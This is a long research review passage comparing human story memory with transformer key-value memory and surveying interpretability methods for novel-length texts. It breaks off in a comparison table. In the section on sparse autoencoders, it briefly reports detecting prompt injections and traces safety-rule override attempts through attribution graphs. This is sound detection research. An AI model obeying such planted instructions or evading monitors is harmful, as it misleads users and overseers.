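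The human scores are slightly inflated because the researchers excluded anyone who got less than half of a task right. Even so, a model with only 410 million parameters did about as well as people at choosing a continuation. Earlier work with boxes had found this ability only in models with billions of parameters and extensive training on code. The new task may be easier because it requires locating an object rather than identifying a box's contents, so the latest sentence about the object is often enough.

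General knowledge doesn't explain the models' success. When Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words such as "rint" and "kel", or with unlikely things such as a volcano, accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the original. The researchers didn't test people on these versions.

Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that the stories are hard for people because of their complexity, not their length. How recently a story had mentioned the object made no significant difference. But the most complex stories were also more than twice as long as the simplest, so the design separates complexity from recency better than it separates complexity from length.

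### What the missing cost means

Small models behave like people in this experiment, but the resemblance disappears as models improve. This is evidence that the largest models do not behave like people, at least for stories with up to four objects. It is weaker evidence about the mechanisms inside them.

First, four objects may be too few to strain large models. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest testing these models until they fail. In lists of twenty groups, the positional signal that models use to tell entities apart blurs in the middle of the list, so performance could well suffer in harder stories. Large models might then resemble people with a much greater capacity.

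Second, people answered from memory, while the models could still attend to every word of the story. If people could see the text while answering, much of their difficulty might disappear too.

The drop in accuracy in small models is just as hard to interpret. A person might lose track of the photo while reading about the key, whereas a model might store both locations and retrieve the wrong one. Drożdż and Heilbron compared how often people and models were wrong, but not which mistakes they made. People and models could score similarly even if people tended to name an object's previous location and models tended to name another object's location.

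### What people keep from a story

Readers don't aim to remember everything. Drożdż and Heilbron cite 2002 research by Fernanda Ferreira and two colleagues, who argued that people often settle for "good-enough" comprehension instead of building a detailed situation model. Someone reading for pleasure may know that Ben has the letter without noticing that he put it in his coat.

People also forget exact wording quickly, as the experiment with the turtles on the log showed. *Lexical semantic content, not syntactic structure, is the main contributor*, a study comparing language models with brain activity, notes that people's memory is too limited to retain the wording of earlier text in detail, so they extract its meaning instead.

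To measure how much remains, Georgiou, Can and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives*, used eight stories of 18 to 130 clauses. About 200 people read each one. Half of them retold it, and the other half saw ten clauses, some genuine and some invented, and said which had been in the story. People sometimes guess correctly, so the researchers estimated the share of clauses that they retained as

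retained = (H − F) / (1 − F)

where H is the share of genuine clauses that people recognised and F is the share of invented clauses that they wrongly accepted. If people recognised 80 percent of the genuine clauses and accepted 20 percent of the invented ones, they would have retained about 75 percent.

The number of clauses that people recalled grew in proportion to the number they retained. This is much better than for lists of random words, where the number recalled follows a square root:

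recalled = √(3π/2 · retained)

A person who retains 16 words recalls about 9 of them, and one who retains 100 recalls only about 22. A story helps recall because each part leads to the next. People mostly retold the stories from beginning to end but recalled lists in both directions.

For the longest story, however, people often summarised several clauses in one. GPT-4, which scored the retellings, tended to count all the summarised clauses as recalled. The number of clauses in the retellings no longer grew in proportion to the length of the story. *Random Tree Model of Meaningful Memory (2024)* models this compression mathematically and predicts that, for sufficiently long stories, the fraction of the story that one sentence of a retelling covers no longer depends on the story's length. If a typical sentence covered a twentieth of the story, it would cover 50 words of a 1,000-word story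 and 5,000 words of a 100,000-word novel.

People also tend to remember the same parts of a story. In *The "Naturalistic Free Recall" dataset*, Raccah, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 229 people each listen to two stories of about 950 to 2,400 words and retell them immediately. In each story, 31 to 44 percent of the events were recalled significantly more often than that story's average event.

### An order nobody read

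Georgiou and colleagues also shuffled the clauses of their stories and gave the shuffled versions to new readers. These readers recognised the clauses about as well as readers of the original stories did, but recalled far fewer of them. Their recall was even worse than people's recall of random words. The clauses were apparently still in memory, but people had trouble retrieving them without a plot to follow.

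Readers recalled the parts they remembered in an order closer to that of the original story, which they had never seen, than to the order in which they had read them. They had partly reconstructed a sensible story from the pieces. This distorts the text, but it is useful for a reader who wants to know what happened.

When a novel is shuffled, the time code that Pink and colleagues found follows the shuffled order instead. The comparison isn't exact, since Georgiou and colleagues' readers retold much shorter stories instead of judging pairs of passages. But it suggests that the similar effect of distance in people and models could come from different processes. Readers may partly reconstruct the order from the plot, while the models retrieve a position.

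People can also reinterpret what they already know about a story. Sava-Segal, Grall and Finn (2025), in *Narrative 'twist' shifts within-individual neural representations of dissociable story features*, scanned the brains of 36 people who heard the same story twice. At first, the story seems to be about a grumpy customer, Steve, and a friendly shopkeeper, Lucy. Halfway through, listeners learn that Steve is trying to survive an apocalypse and Lucy is a robot undermining him.

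Brain activity differed more between the two hearings for the part of the story before the twist than for the part after it. This gap was especially large in regions that earlier research links to situation models, and absent in the primary auditory cortex, which responds to the sound itself. Repeated hearings of another story, which had no twist, did not produce a similar pattern.

A transformer can't change the vectors it stored before the twist. But it could show the same effect if it received the story twice, because tokens in the second copy can attend to the twist in the first. The experiment measured how people processed the opening the second time, so it doesn't show whether the twist had already changed their memory of it. If the twist had, human memory would differ in this way from a transformer's key-value cache.

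### A complete record can still be hard to search

Unlike human memory, the cache keeps vectors for every token, including the exact words that readers forget. Pink and colleagues describe a transformer's access to earlier text as effectively lossless and human retrieval as inherently lossy.

One reply is that storing something doesn't guarantee that the model can retrieve it. An attention head's weights sum to one, so every token competes with all the others. Suppose the score of the right token exceeds the scores of n other tokens by a margin g. Its share of the attention is then

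weight = 1 / (1 + n · e^(−g))

If the right token's attention score is 5 higher than every other token's, it gets 60 percent of the attention among 100 others, 1.5 percent among 10,000, and about 0.1 percent among the 130,000 tokens of a novel. In the novel, the token is still in the cache, but almost everything the head retrieves comes from other tokens.

Attention heads can learn much larger margins. For example, the head that retrieves the time code has a large margin when a question quotes a passage word for word. If the question is vaguer, such as one about a letter in a book full of letters, the margin may be small, and the model could in effect forget the passage even though it still stores everything.

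### Keys and values in the brain

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, propose that human memory has a similar design. They compare the keys to a book's index, which helps a reader find the right page, and the values to the pages, which contain the information. In their account, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores the keys, and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the values. The keys need to be easy to tell apart, while the values need to preserve the content.

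On this view, people forget mainly because they can't retrieve a memory, and much less because the memory is gone. Gershman and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence:

- In experiments by Richard Shiffrin, people studied a series of word lists and then recalled the list before the last one. The length of that list affected how well they did, but the length of the last list did not. New words had therefore not pushed out the old ones.
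- In another study, people learned where words belonged on a display. As time passed, they could recall fewer locations, but those they did recall were as precise as before.
- People can often tell that they know the answer to a question before they can produce it. A question might match a key without yet bringing back the value.

The readers of shuffled stories fit this account too, since they recognised clauses that they could not recall.

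But the account mainly explains how people retrieve memories and leaves open how much of a story they store. If readers store the gist and never the exact wording, their memory differs from the cache even before retrieval. Poor retrieval alone would not turn a cache full of words into a summary.

Human memory and transformers may also differ in their keys. Gershman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned overlapping routes. As they learned, their hippocampal activity for the shared stretches became less similar, which presumably helped them tell the routes apart. A transformer can't adjust its stored keys in this way, so if Anna writes a second letter in chapter 30, the key for the first stays the same.

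Gershman and colleagues also say that how the brain could implement such a memory is still an open question. Their account makes it plausible that brains and language models share a principle, but it does not show that a reader's brain performs the same steps as an attention head.

### Predicting the brain from a model

A different line of research compares representations directly. People read or listen to a story in a scanner, and a language model processes the same text. For each small region of the brain, researchers then look for the weights w that best predict its activity from the model's activations h:

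predicted activity(t) = Σ w(i) · h(i, t)

Researchers fit the weights on one part of the story and test the predictions on another. A good score means the activations contain information that varies with the brain's response.

Varying how much earlier text a model receives might reveal how much context the brain uses. Aw and Toneva (2022) tried this in *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment*, using brain recordings of eight people reading a 5,176-word chapter of *Harry Potter*. Predictions of brain activity improved as the models received up to about 500 words of context, with no further improvement up to 1,000. Earlier studies with older models had found a peak at about 50 words.

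The peak rose tenfold when researchers used different models, an increase Aw and Toneva attribute to models designed for longer texts. A peak can therefore show where a model stops making good use of context, even if a reader is still using it, so a peak at 500 words does not show that the brain integrates 500 words.

Other studies also found limits to how much additional context helps. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* compared people's guesses about the next word in a story with GPT-2's predictions. The correlation rose from 0.46 with two words of context to 0.79 with 100 words and then levelled off. In *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain*, predictions of brain activity during conversation first improved and then got worse as the model received more context.

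Aw and Toneva also trained their four models to summarise chapters of books. The training improved predictions of brain activity, but only when the models received at least 20 words of context. The improvement was larger for character names than for words about emotions or movement. Training one of the models to summarise news articles did not help much. Learning to follow a story may therefore make a model's representations more like a reader's, though all the models are small and several years old.

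### A memory that fades

Staub, Rabe and colleagues (2025) used longer stories in *Coherence in the brain unfolds across separable temporal regimes*. One man lay in a scanner and listened to thirteen German crime stories, which had a median length of about half an hour and totaled more than seven hours. The researchers calculated two signals from Llama-3.3-70B. "Shift" measures how likely an event boundary is at each word, according to the model. "Drift" measures how quickly a running average of the model's activations changes, in which older words gradually count less.

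Shift predicted activity mainly in regions for hearing and language, even after the researchers accounted for punctuation. Drift predicted activity in regions that integrate information over longer periods, such as the angular gyrus and precuneus. It did so most consistently across stories when the average faded at an intermediate rate, and less consistently when the average faded very quickly or very slowly.

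This suggests that these regions give more weight to recent context than to earlier parts of the story. But the researchers added the fading average themselves, so the result is evidence that it is a useful way to summarise activations, not that Llama has a fading memory. The result also comes from one listener, and other parts of the brain could still hold a lasting memory of earlier events.

### What a good prediction establishes

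*Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* describes earlier findings as suggesting that learning to predict words is enough to make models converge on brain-like computations, although it stresses that a gap remains. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offer a simpler explanation. A model has to represent many properties of language to predict words well, and the brain responds to many of the same properties. In their analyses, the representations within a model that best predicted future words predicted brain activity less well than other representations did.

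Even evidence that the brain anticipates particular words is disputed. Antonello (2026) explains in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* that neighbouring words are related, so brain activity can appear to contain information about the next word simply because it reflects the current ones.

A linear mapping from a model's activations to brain activity can succeed just because both reflect the same property of the text, such as how fast the words come. Probes have the same problem, since they can find information that a model never uses. In *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues found that word rate and position in the text predicted brain activity about as well as trained language models did on the datasets they tested. Some earlier studies had also split neighbouring moments between the training and test data, which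 makes predictions look more accurate than they are. However, an expert review in *Open reviews (2025)* notes that this mistake affects one line of papers and that many other studies avoid it.

One remedy is to compare a model's activations with its input embeddings, which contain no context. If the activations predict no more than the embeddings do, the score is not evidence of memory for the story. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts (2026)* recommends this control, which also showed that the decoder for bAbI stories tracked them without help from the model's memory.

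Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, sets a much higher standard. A model has to pass all of these tests:

1. Its activations predict brain activity better than simple properties of the text and deliberately spoiled versions of the activations, such as versions shifted in time.
2. The pattern of its similarities to different parts of the brain matches the pattern found between brains.
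3. Removing a proposed mechanism from the model's activations specifically worsens the predictions that should depend on it.
4. Its score comes reasonably close to how well one brain recording predicts another.

No model passed any of the tests in three datasets of electrical and magnetic brain recordings. But only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the first test had a positive prediction score, so the recordings or the analysis may have been poorly suited to finding a resemblance. When Jia tested brain recordings against each other in the second test, one dataset passed and another did not. The study shows how much evidence a claim about mechanism would need, and Jia doesn't generalize the negative result to all language models.

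There is also evidence that the resemblance matters for language ability. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind (2026)*, researchers trained models to predict brain activity badly while keeping their ability to predict words. The models became worse at tests of grammar and meaning, and the researchers conclude that resembling the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. But the training may have removed information about grammar and meaning, which both the brain predictions and the tests depend on. This would fit Antonello and Huth's explanation equally well.

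### A working hypothesis or a superficial likeness?

Researchers can use language models to study human memory without assuming that the two work in the same way. Pink and colleagues point out that it is difficult to intervene on a person's memory of a long experience, whereas researchers can inspect and change every activation in an open model. A mechanism found in a model shows one way to solve a problem, and researchers can then look for signs of it in people. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* similarly treats language models as an alternative framework for explaining how the brain processes language.

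Others think the differences are too large for this to work well. *Lexical semantic content, not syntactic structure, is the main contributor* argues that people and models probably represent earlier context in memory very differently. If so, comparing a model with a person may be wrong even when both get the same story, because the model receives every earlier word while the person has only a memory of them.

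A model can be useful for predicting brain activity without explaining what the brain does. *Only Brains Align with Brains*, a study of vision, suggests that this distinction could make the disagreement more precise. In it, models that predicted a brain region equally well differed sharply in how they related to other regions, and even the best often missed patterns that were stable from one person to another.

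It seems reasonable to treat what is found in models as a working hypothesis about human memory, as long as the hypothesis can be proved wrong. If people keep track of time with a code that ignores the plot, they should judge the order of events in a shuffled novel about as well as in the original. Georgiou and colleagues found that readers rearranged shuffled stories towards their original order, which gives some reason to doubt this prediction. Even if the prediction is wrong, the model would have been useful for making it specific enough to test.

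### Would a smaller memory be more human?

If the complete cache is the main difference, a model that has to compress its past might be a closer match to human memory. Recurrent networks have to do this because they process a text word by word and carry forward a memory of fixed size. *Linguistics and human brain*, a 2026 review, explains that these networks suited early comparisons with the brain because they update an internal state as they read, much as researchers thought people do.

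The key-value account shows what such a memory gives up. Gershman and colleagues explain that if attention uses raw scores instead of turning them into weights that sum to one, it can store all the keys and values in a single matrix M. Retrieval with a query q then gives

qM = Σ (q · k(n)) v(n)

The matrix doesn't grow with the story, but every stored item adds some interference. If the keys were random vectors of length 1 with d entries, the interference from N items would be about √(N/d) times as strong as the item the model is retrieving. With 128 entries, it would be about half as strong for the 30 tokens of the letter story, but about 32 times as strong for a novel of 130,000 tokens. Trained models can use better keys, use many such matrices and discard old material, but they must still lose some information, as readers do.

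Gershman and colleagues note that in many memory models, retrieval collapses once the number of stored items passes a threshold. Human memory declines more gradually. MESH and Vector-HaSH, two designs inspired by the hippocampus, reproduce this gradual decline by using a fixed set of well-separated addresses for stored items.

The timing of updates may matter too. In *Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event-based time scales*, 34 people listened to a one-hour story in a scanner. The researchers used two recurrent networks, one that updated its context continuously and one that updated it only occasionally, to calculate how surprising each word was given shorter or longer stretches of context. Surprise calculated with occasional updates predicted activity along a series of brain regions, from short to long time scales, while surprise calculated with continuous updates predicted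 activity only at short ones. This favours a memory that changes mainly at event boundaries, but it doesn't show that either recurrent network is closer to the brain than a transformer.

Imitating a feature of human memory doesn't guarantee human-like behaviour, either, as EM-LLM's failure to judge the order of passages in a novel shows.

A model's compressed memory would resemble human memory only if it lost the same things that people lose. Georgiou and colleagues found that people were most likely to recall the clauses whose meaning was closest to that of the whole story. A recurrent model, by contrast, is trained to predict the next word, so it might keep the name of the street where Anna is walking, because the name may soon come up again, and lose the quarrel that explains why she left.

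## Which interpretability methods can handle a whole novel?

Researchers have found most of the known mechanisms using texts that would fit on a page. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) points out that many interpretability studies leave texts of more than 100 tokens to future work. A novel is about a thousand times that length. At that scale, some methods need too much memory or computing time, and others still run but no longer give a clear answer.

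### What 100,000 tokens cost

Llama-3.1-8B can read a 100,000-token novel all at once. It has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in total.

The attention weights are the largest item. Each token has one weight for itself and one for every earlier token, so a single head has

100,000 × 100,001 / 2 ≈ 5 billion weights

and 1,024 heads have about 5 trillion. At two bytes per weight, that is 10 terabytes. Software that also reserves space for the unused half of the grid, where tokens would attend to later ones, needs twice as much. In ordinary use, the model computes the weights in small blocks and discards them. A researcher who wants to inspect them all has to keep them.

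The key-value cache is much smaller, because groups of four heads share their keys and values. Each layer therefore stores eight keys and eight values per token, with 128 numbers in each:

32 layers × 8 × 2 × 128 numbers × 100,000 tokens × 2 bytes ≈ 13 GB

This fits on one large graphics processor together with the model.

The third figure is the number of places to patch, which is 3.2 million with one vector per token and layer (32 layers × 100,000 tokens). If each run took ten seconds, patching them one at a time would take about a year for one question about one pair of texts.

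Nearly all of the 5 trillion attention weights belong to the tokens of the novel. The last token of a question has only about 100,000 weights per head, or 100 million in all, which take up 0.2 GB. Retrieval on demand happens at the question, so studying it takes little memory. A running state would form somewhere among the 100,000 tokens before the question, so researchers who examine only the question to save memory could easily find retrieval and miss a running state.

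### Patching needs a twin

There is a fast way to estimate the effects of millions of patches. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, uses calculus instead of a separate run for each patch:

effect ≈ (h(twin) − h(original)) · ∂M/∂h

Here h is the vector at one token and layer, and M is again the model's preference for one answer over the other. The derivative shows how sensitive M is to small changes in h. One run on each text and one backward pass through the model give an estimate for every position. But the estimate assumes that M changes in proportion to the patch, which may be badly wrong when a patch makes an attention head switch its attention from one token to another. Researchers therefore have to confirm the largest effects with real patches. Tracing the connections between components takes even more work because, as *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting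 Large Language Models* (2026) explains, testing each possible connection separately requires more computation as the number of connections grows.

Writing the twin text is a harder problem, and more computing power doesn't solve it. A twin is easy to write for a short text. In one standard test, a model completes "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", and the twin changes only the first year, to 1301.

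Suppose that in chapter 20 of a novel Ben moves the letter to his coat, and in the twin he moves it to his bag. In chapter 25 he hangs the coat in the hall, and in chapter 30 a policeman searches it. If the researcher changes only chapter 20, the later chapters of the twin contradict it, and the model may base its answer on the policeman's search. If the researcher rewrites the later chapters too, the texts differ in hundreds of places, and any of those differences may explain why a patch changes the answer. Rewriting also shifts the later tokens, so token 60,000 in one version no longer corresponds to token 60,000 in the other.

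Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting the letter story into an existing novel that doesn't otherwise mention the letter, so that the two versions differ by one word. But the rest of the novel is then filler, like the sentences that Gur-Arieh and colleagues added to their lists, and the experiment no longer tests how a model follows a plot.

A researcher could also keep the novel fixed and change the question, patching activations between "Where did Anna put the letter?" and "Where is the letter now?" The key-value cache for the novel is identical in both runs, so any difference arises at the question. This can show how the model selects one location over another, but not what it computed while processing the novel.

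A third option is to remove information instead of replacing it, as Pink and colleagues did with the time code. This needs no twin, but the researcher must already know which part of the activation to remove.

### Too few moves for a probe

Probes need much less memory and compute. For the whole novel, the residual stream vectors from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B take up about 0.8 GB, and training a linear classifier on them is quick. The bottleneck is labelling, because someone has to record where the letter is, who has it and what Anna believes at every point in the book. A language model could write the labels instead, but then the probe would be trained on that model's mistakes.

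Even 100,000 labelled tokens may provide very few independent examples. If the letter moves once, halfway through the book, the probe only has to distinguish the first half from the second. It could do this using the time code alone, and so predict the letter's location perfectly from activations that contain no information about the letter.

Several controls can rule out such explanations:

| What the probe may be reading | Control |
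|---|---|
| How far into the book the passage is | train on some books and test on others, in which the move comes at a different point |
| The topic or setting of the scene | train the same probe on the input embeddings of the passage |
| The place mentioned last | score only the points where that place is the wrong answer |
| Chance patterns in a few long stretches of text | give each stretch between two moves a random label and train again |

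The third control matters most for facts that change. Suppose the place mentioned last is the right answer at 90 percent of the points in a book. A probe that reads only the last-mentioned place will be 90 percent accurate overall but wrong at all the remaining points.

The last control is a version of the random labels that Barez and colleagues recommend. If every token had its own random label, the control would be much harder than the real task, where the answer stays the same for thousands of tokens, so almost any probe would seem to pass.

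Pink and colleagues' time code passes the first of these tests, because the direction they fitted on random nouns also worked on other texts. Researchers can check whether a model uses the information a probe detects by erasing that information and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. This method is called amnesic probing, and Barez and colleagues' survey also covers it.

### Averages over passages

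Pink and colleagues have also released ICMemory-Kit, an open-source toolkit for experiments on how models remember long texts. Their experiment on a 93,000-token novel is a good example of how to limit the computation needed.

First, they averaged over passages, which left only 1,200 vectors per head for the list of nouns. Second, they analysed one head at a time, so they never needed the 5 trillion attention weights. Third, they intervened only at the question's tokens.

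The third choice saves the most computation. An intervention at the question leaves the novel's key-value cache unchanged, so a researcher can compute the cache once and process only the question in each run. Testing each of the smaller model's 1,024 heads on 296 pairs of passages, in both orders, takes about 600,000 runs. If every run processed the whole novel, the total would be 56 billion tokens.

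The search still required too much compute to complete for Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads. Pink and colleagues tested the 20 heads that scored highest for retrieving the time code and another 160 chosen at random. They left more than 96 percent untested, so the larger model could have another head that matters.

Averaging works well for the time code because all the tokens in a passage have nearly the same position. Position also changes steadily through the book, which helps principal component analysis find it. But a fact such as the location of a letter may affect the vectors at only two or three tokens, and an average over 50 words would largely remove it. Averaging would suit mood or setting better than a change to a single fact.

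### What sparse autoencoders miss

A standard sparse autoencoder represents each token separately, so its output grows with the length of the text. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained standard autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B with 128 active features per token. A novel of 100,000 tokens would therefore produce 12.8 million feature activations in a single layer, many of them for particular words or punctuation marks.

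Der and colleagues' remedy is to average the activations over a whole stretch of text T before training:

x̄ = (1/|T|) · Σ x(t), for all tokens t in T

The autoencoder then describes the entire stretch with 128 features. It was trained on single turns of chatbot conversations, but was also tried on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times as long as the average training example. In a 30,023-token research paper on computer graphics, it found features for computer graphics and deep learning, while the ordinary autoencoder missed computer graphics.

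Averaged features gave a fuller description of conversation turns in one test but made the turns harder to identify in another. A language model judging which list of features described a turn more completely chose the averaged features in 88 percent of comparisons. When the judge had to use the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74 percent of the time with averaged features and 95 percent with the most active features of the ordinary autoencoder. The loss of detail would be worse in fiction, because a ten-token sentence about the letter contributes less than 0.3 percent of the average over a 3,700-token chapter.

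Other researchers keep one description per token but encourage some features to change slowly. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides the features into two groups in advance. Training rewards the high-level group for staying similar from one token to the next and for differing between texts, while the low-level group can fluctuate. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that such an autoencoder still has to reproduce each token's activation, so it is rewarded for capturing surface detail. The paper proposes training on longer chunks instead.

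*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* lets the training decide how slow each feature should be. Feature j has a stored strength h, which combines its previous value with its new activation a:

h(t) = λ · h(t−1) + (1 − λ) · a(t)

The closer λ is to 1, the longer the feature lasts. The method caps λ at 0.999, where a feature loses half its strength every 693 tokens unless something reactivates it. After 5,000 tokens, less than 1 percent is left. The autoencoder also starts from zero in each training sequence of 256 tokens, so it has little chance to learn about anything that lasts longer. A feature that became active when Anna hid the letter in chapter 2 would have faded long before chapter 20.

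Another problem with slow features is that their formula carries information forward whether or not the language model does, so the researchers also checked ordinary features in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. After a feature became active, later activations stayed aligned with it for longer in real documents than in texts pieced together from unrelated sentences. Something therefore persists in the models' own activations, though the models may not be storing it. A document about chemistry keeps mentioning chemistry, which could renew the signal at every sentence.

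Their test with a prompt injection, a hidden instruction planted in a text to mislead a model, is a better comparison to a story because a single early event left a trace that mattered later. The slow features kept the injection detectable over long contexts, and changing them affected the judgement of a model that was monitoring the text. As with ordinary autoencoders, though, a feature for one particular letter is unlikely.

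### Explaining where a head attends

An attribution graph connects features that are active on a particular prompt and shows how much each contributes to the others and to the model's answer. To make these contributions easy to calculate, the usual method holds the attention patterns fixed. The graph can then show that information moved from "coat" to the answer, but not why a head attended to "coat" instead of "desk", which is mainly what a researcher wants to know when a fact has changed.

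*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) makes the same criticism. The problem also arises in simpler texts. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The ordinary graph has a strong connection from the first "Sally" to this answer, but this connection explains very little.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by splitting up the attention score. If a sparse autoencoder describes both tokens as sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token:

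score = Σ Σ a(i) · b(j) · (f(i)ᵀ W f(j)) + terms for biases and errors

Here a(i) and b(j) are the strengths of features i and j at the two tokens, f(i) and f(j) are their directions, and the matrix W combines the head's query and key weights. The largest terms show which features made the head attend to that token.

In the Sally example, one group of heads attended partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from these heads' keys at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and suggested typical names for aunts. They had to make this change in 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they kept the other heads' attention fixed, so the other heads normally compensate.

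The same method could show whether a question about the letter matches an ordering label at "coat", the name of its owner or just a general feature for places. But the attention a token receives also depends on the scores of the other tokens, and a high score at one token doesn't explain a low score at another. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the score at every token but have no automatic way to find which of the other tokens are important, and for a question about a novel there are 100,000 candidates.

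The problem is easier when the researcher knows the rivals in advance. The ratio of two attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

weight(coat) / weight(desk) = exp(score(coat) − score(desk))

This difference is again a sum over pairs of features, so a researcher can list the terms that favour the coat. The method then needs only two tokens instead of 100,000, but it would miss an unexpected rival, such as a different letter in chapter 12.

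Newer methods divide the score in other ways. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* finds small groups of directions in which matching queries and keys align, including some for binding, without first training a sparse autoencoder. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), from October, splits up the model's weights, with a separate calculation for each distance between two tokens. That could be useful for a novel, because rotary position encodings make the score also depend on this distance. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic built HeadVis, an interactive viewer that lets researchers see what a head does across many texts.

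The graphs also have to become much smaller. With 128 features per token in four layers, a graph of a novel could have 51 million nodes. Der and colleagues build graphs from their averaged features, so a graph of forty chapters would have at most 20,480 nodes. For a 14-turn conversation, they reduced a graph from 10.4 million connections to about 110,000 and traced a model's repetitive output to features that represent attempts to override its safety rules.

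But connections between long passages can be weak evidence. Der and colleagues wrote twelve paragraphs of instructions and asked questions that were each about one of them. The relevant paragraph's share was always higher than it was for a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. The graphs' predictions also matched the effects of real interventions less closely as conversations got longer.

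### Training a model to attend less

Another way to make attention easier to study is to change the model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) add a gate, either open or closed, between every pair of tokens. The probability that a gate opens depends on how well the query matches the key. They then train the model further to minimize the number of open gates while keeping its prediction error below a set limit.

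In short texts, the models needed few of their attention connections. GPT-2, trained on sequences of 64 tokens, needed only 0.22 percent of them, and OLMo-7B, trained on sequences of 512 tokens, needed 0.44 percent. On a task that required copying a letter from earlier in a sequence, nine heads explained 90 percent of the sparse GPT-2's behaviour, while the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to reach the same level.

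Attribution graphs also became simpler. In GPT-2, explaining 90 percent of a typical connection took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads. Calculating how attention contributed to a graph took minutes instead of hours. For the sentence "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for most of the path from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.

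The longest test by Draye and colleagues used a model with a billion parameters and a window of 8,192 tokens. The model kept about 0.4 percent of its connections, and both it and the ordinary version were about 92 percent accurate at finding facts hidden in long texts. This shows that sparse attention can preserve retrieval over several thousand tokens, but the researchers did not trace how the model found the facts. They describe interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge.

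For a novel, even 0.4 percent of 5 trillion connections is 20 billion, which is far too many to inspect by hand. A more basic problem is that the training changes how the model works. Only 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads in the sparse GPT-2 were also among the most important in the original. A mechanism in the sparse model shows one way to solve a task, but researchers would have to test separately whether the original model solves it the same way.

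### Blocking a passage

Researchers can also block the model's attention to part of the text without changing its weights. If they block attention from the question to chapter 20 and the answer changes from "coat" to "desk", the model needed that chapter to know about the move. This method doesn't require a matched second version of the text, and the only label it needs is the correct answer.

Blocking attention to passages can also take few model runs. A novel of 100,000 tokens has 2,000 passages of 50 tokens. If only one of them matters, blocking half of the remaining candidates each time will find it in eleven runs. This search fails if two passages each give the answer, because the model can use one while the other is blocked. Blocking also redistributes attention, so a wrong answer might be due to the extra attention on other passages.

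The result depends on which tokens the researcher blocks. If the question cannot attend to chapter 20 but later chapters can, the model might still answer correctly because later tokens carry the letter's location forward. The researcher could test for this by also blocking the later chapters from attending to chapter 20 and checking whether the answer changes, provided that those chapters don't mention the location themselves.

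Rosser and colleagues' *Stream* comes close to this kind of experiment. It divides the text into blocks of, for example, 32 tokens and repeatedly narrows the search to the earlier blocks that best match each new one. It then looks for the smallest number of blocks that still lets the model produce the same next two tokens. Memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text, not the square of the length, so an ordinary graphics card could handle 100,000 tokens.

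The reported tests of Stream used texts shorter than a novel. Stream removed 97 to 99 percent of the attention connections in written reasoning of up to 10,000 tokens, and 90 to 96 percent when a small Gemma model had to find a sentence hidden in up to 20,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the researchers compared a version that kept just enough blocks of connections for the model to find the sentence with one that kept too few. The difference showed two routes by which the information seemed to reach the answer.

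Rosser and colleagues say they make no causal claims based on Stream. It selects connections by their attention scores, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the information matters to the model's output. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found only a weak relationship between how much attention a word received and how important it was for a model's output. Stream also doesn't analyze the MLP layers or the residual stream.

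The pruning can even create a false position effect. Stream keeps the same number of earlier blocks throughout the text, although later tokens have more to choose from. It therefore prunes more heavily near the end, and in texts of more than 8,000 tokens the model began to miss sentences hidden there. In a novel, this could be mistaken for a weakness in the model's memory for the final chapters. Letting the number of blocks grow with the text should fix the problem.

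### Descriptions in words

Asking for a description of an activation may be the most convenient method. Barez and colleagues' survey covers two ways to do this. Patchscopes copies an activation into a separate prompt, where the language model itself generates a description of what the activation contains. LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about activations.

With either method, a researcher could take the vector at the final full stop of a novel and ask where the letter is. A correct answer would suggest that the vector contains part of a running state. Neither method would need a new probe for every fact, and both would also work for information that is hard to label, such as why Anna distrusts Ben.

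The answer may come from the model that describes the vector, not from the vector itself. Given a vector about a letter and a study, that model may answer "in the desk" only because letters are often kept there. Books in its training data are an even bigger problem, since a vector that only identifies *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* could be enough to produce the murderer's name. A better test would use an invented story with unlikely locations, along with a control vector from a version in which the letter is somewhere else. Even then, as with a probe, only an intervention would show that the original model uses the information.

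### The methods side by side

Some of the longest texts in the table are not novels, and some of the tests measured only part of what a study of narrative state would need to measure.

| Method | Question it can answer | Longest text tried | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching with a twin text | Which token and layer carry this fact? | about 10,000 tokens, mostly filler | in a real plot, one changed fact affects many later passages |
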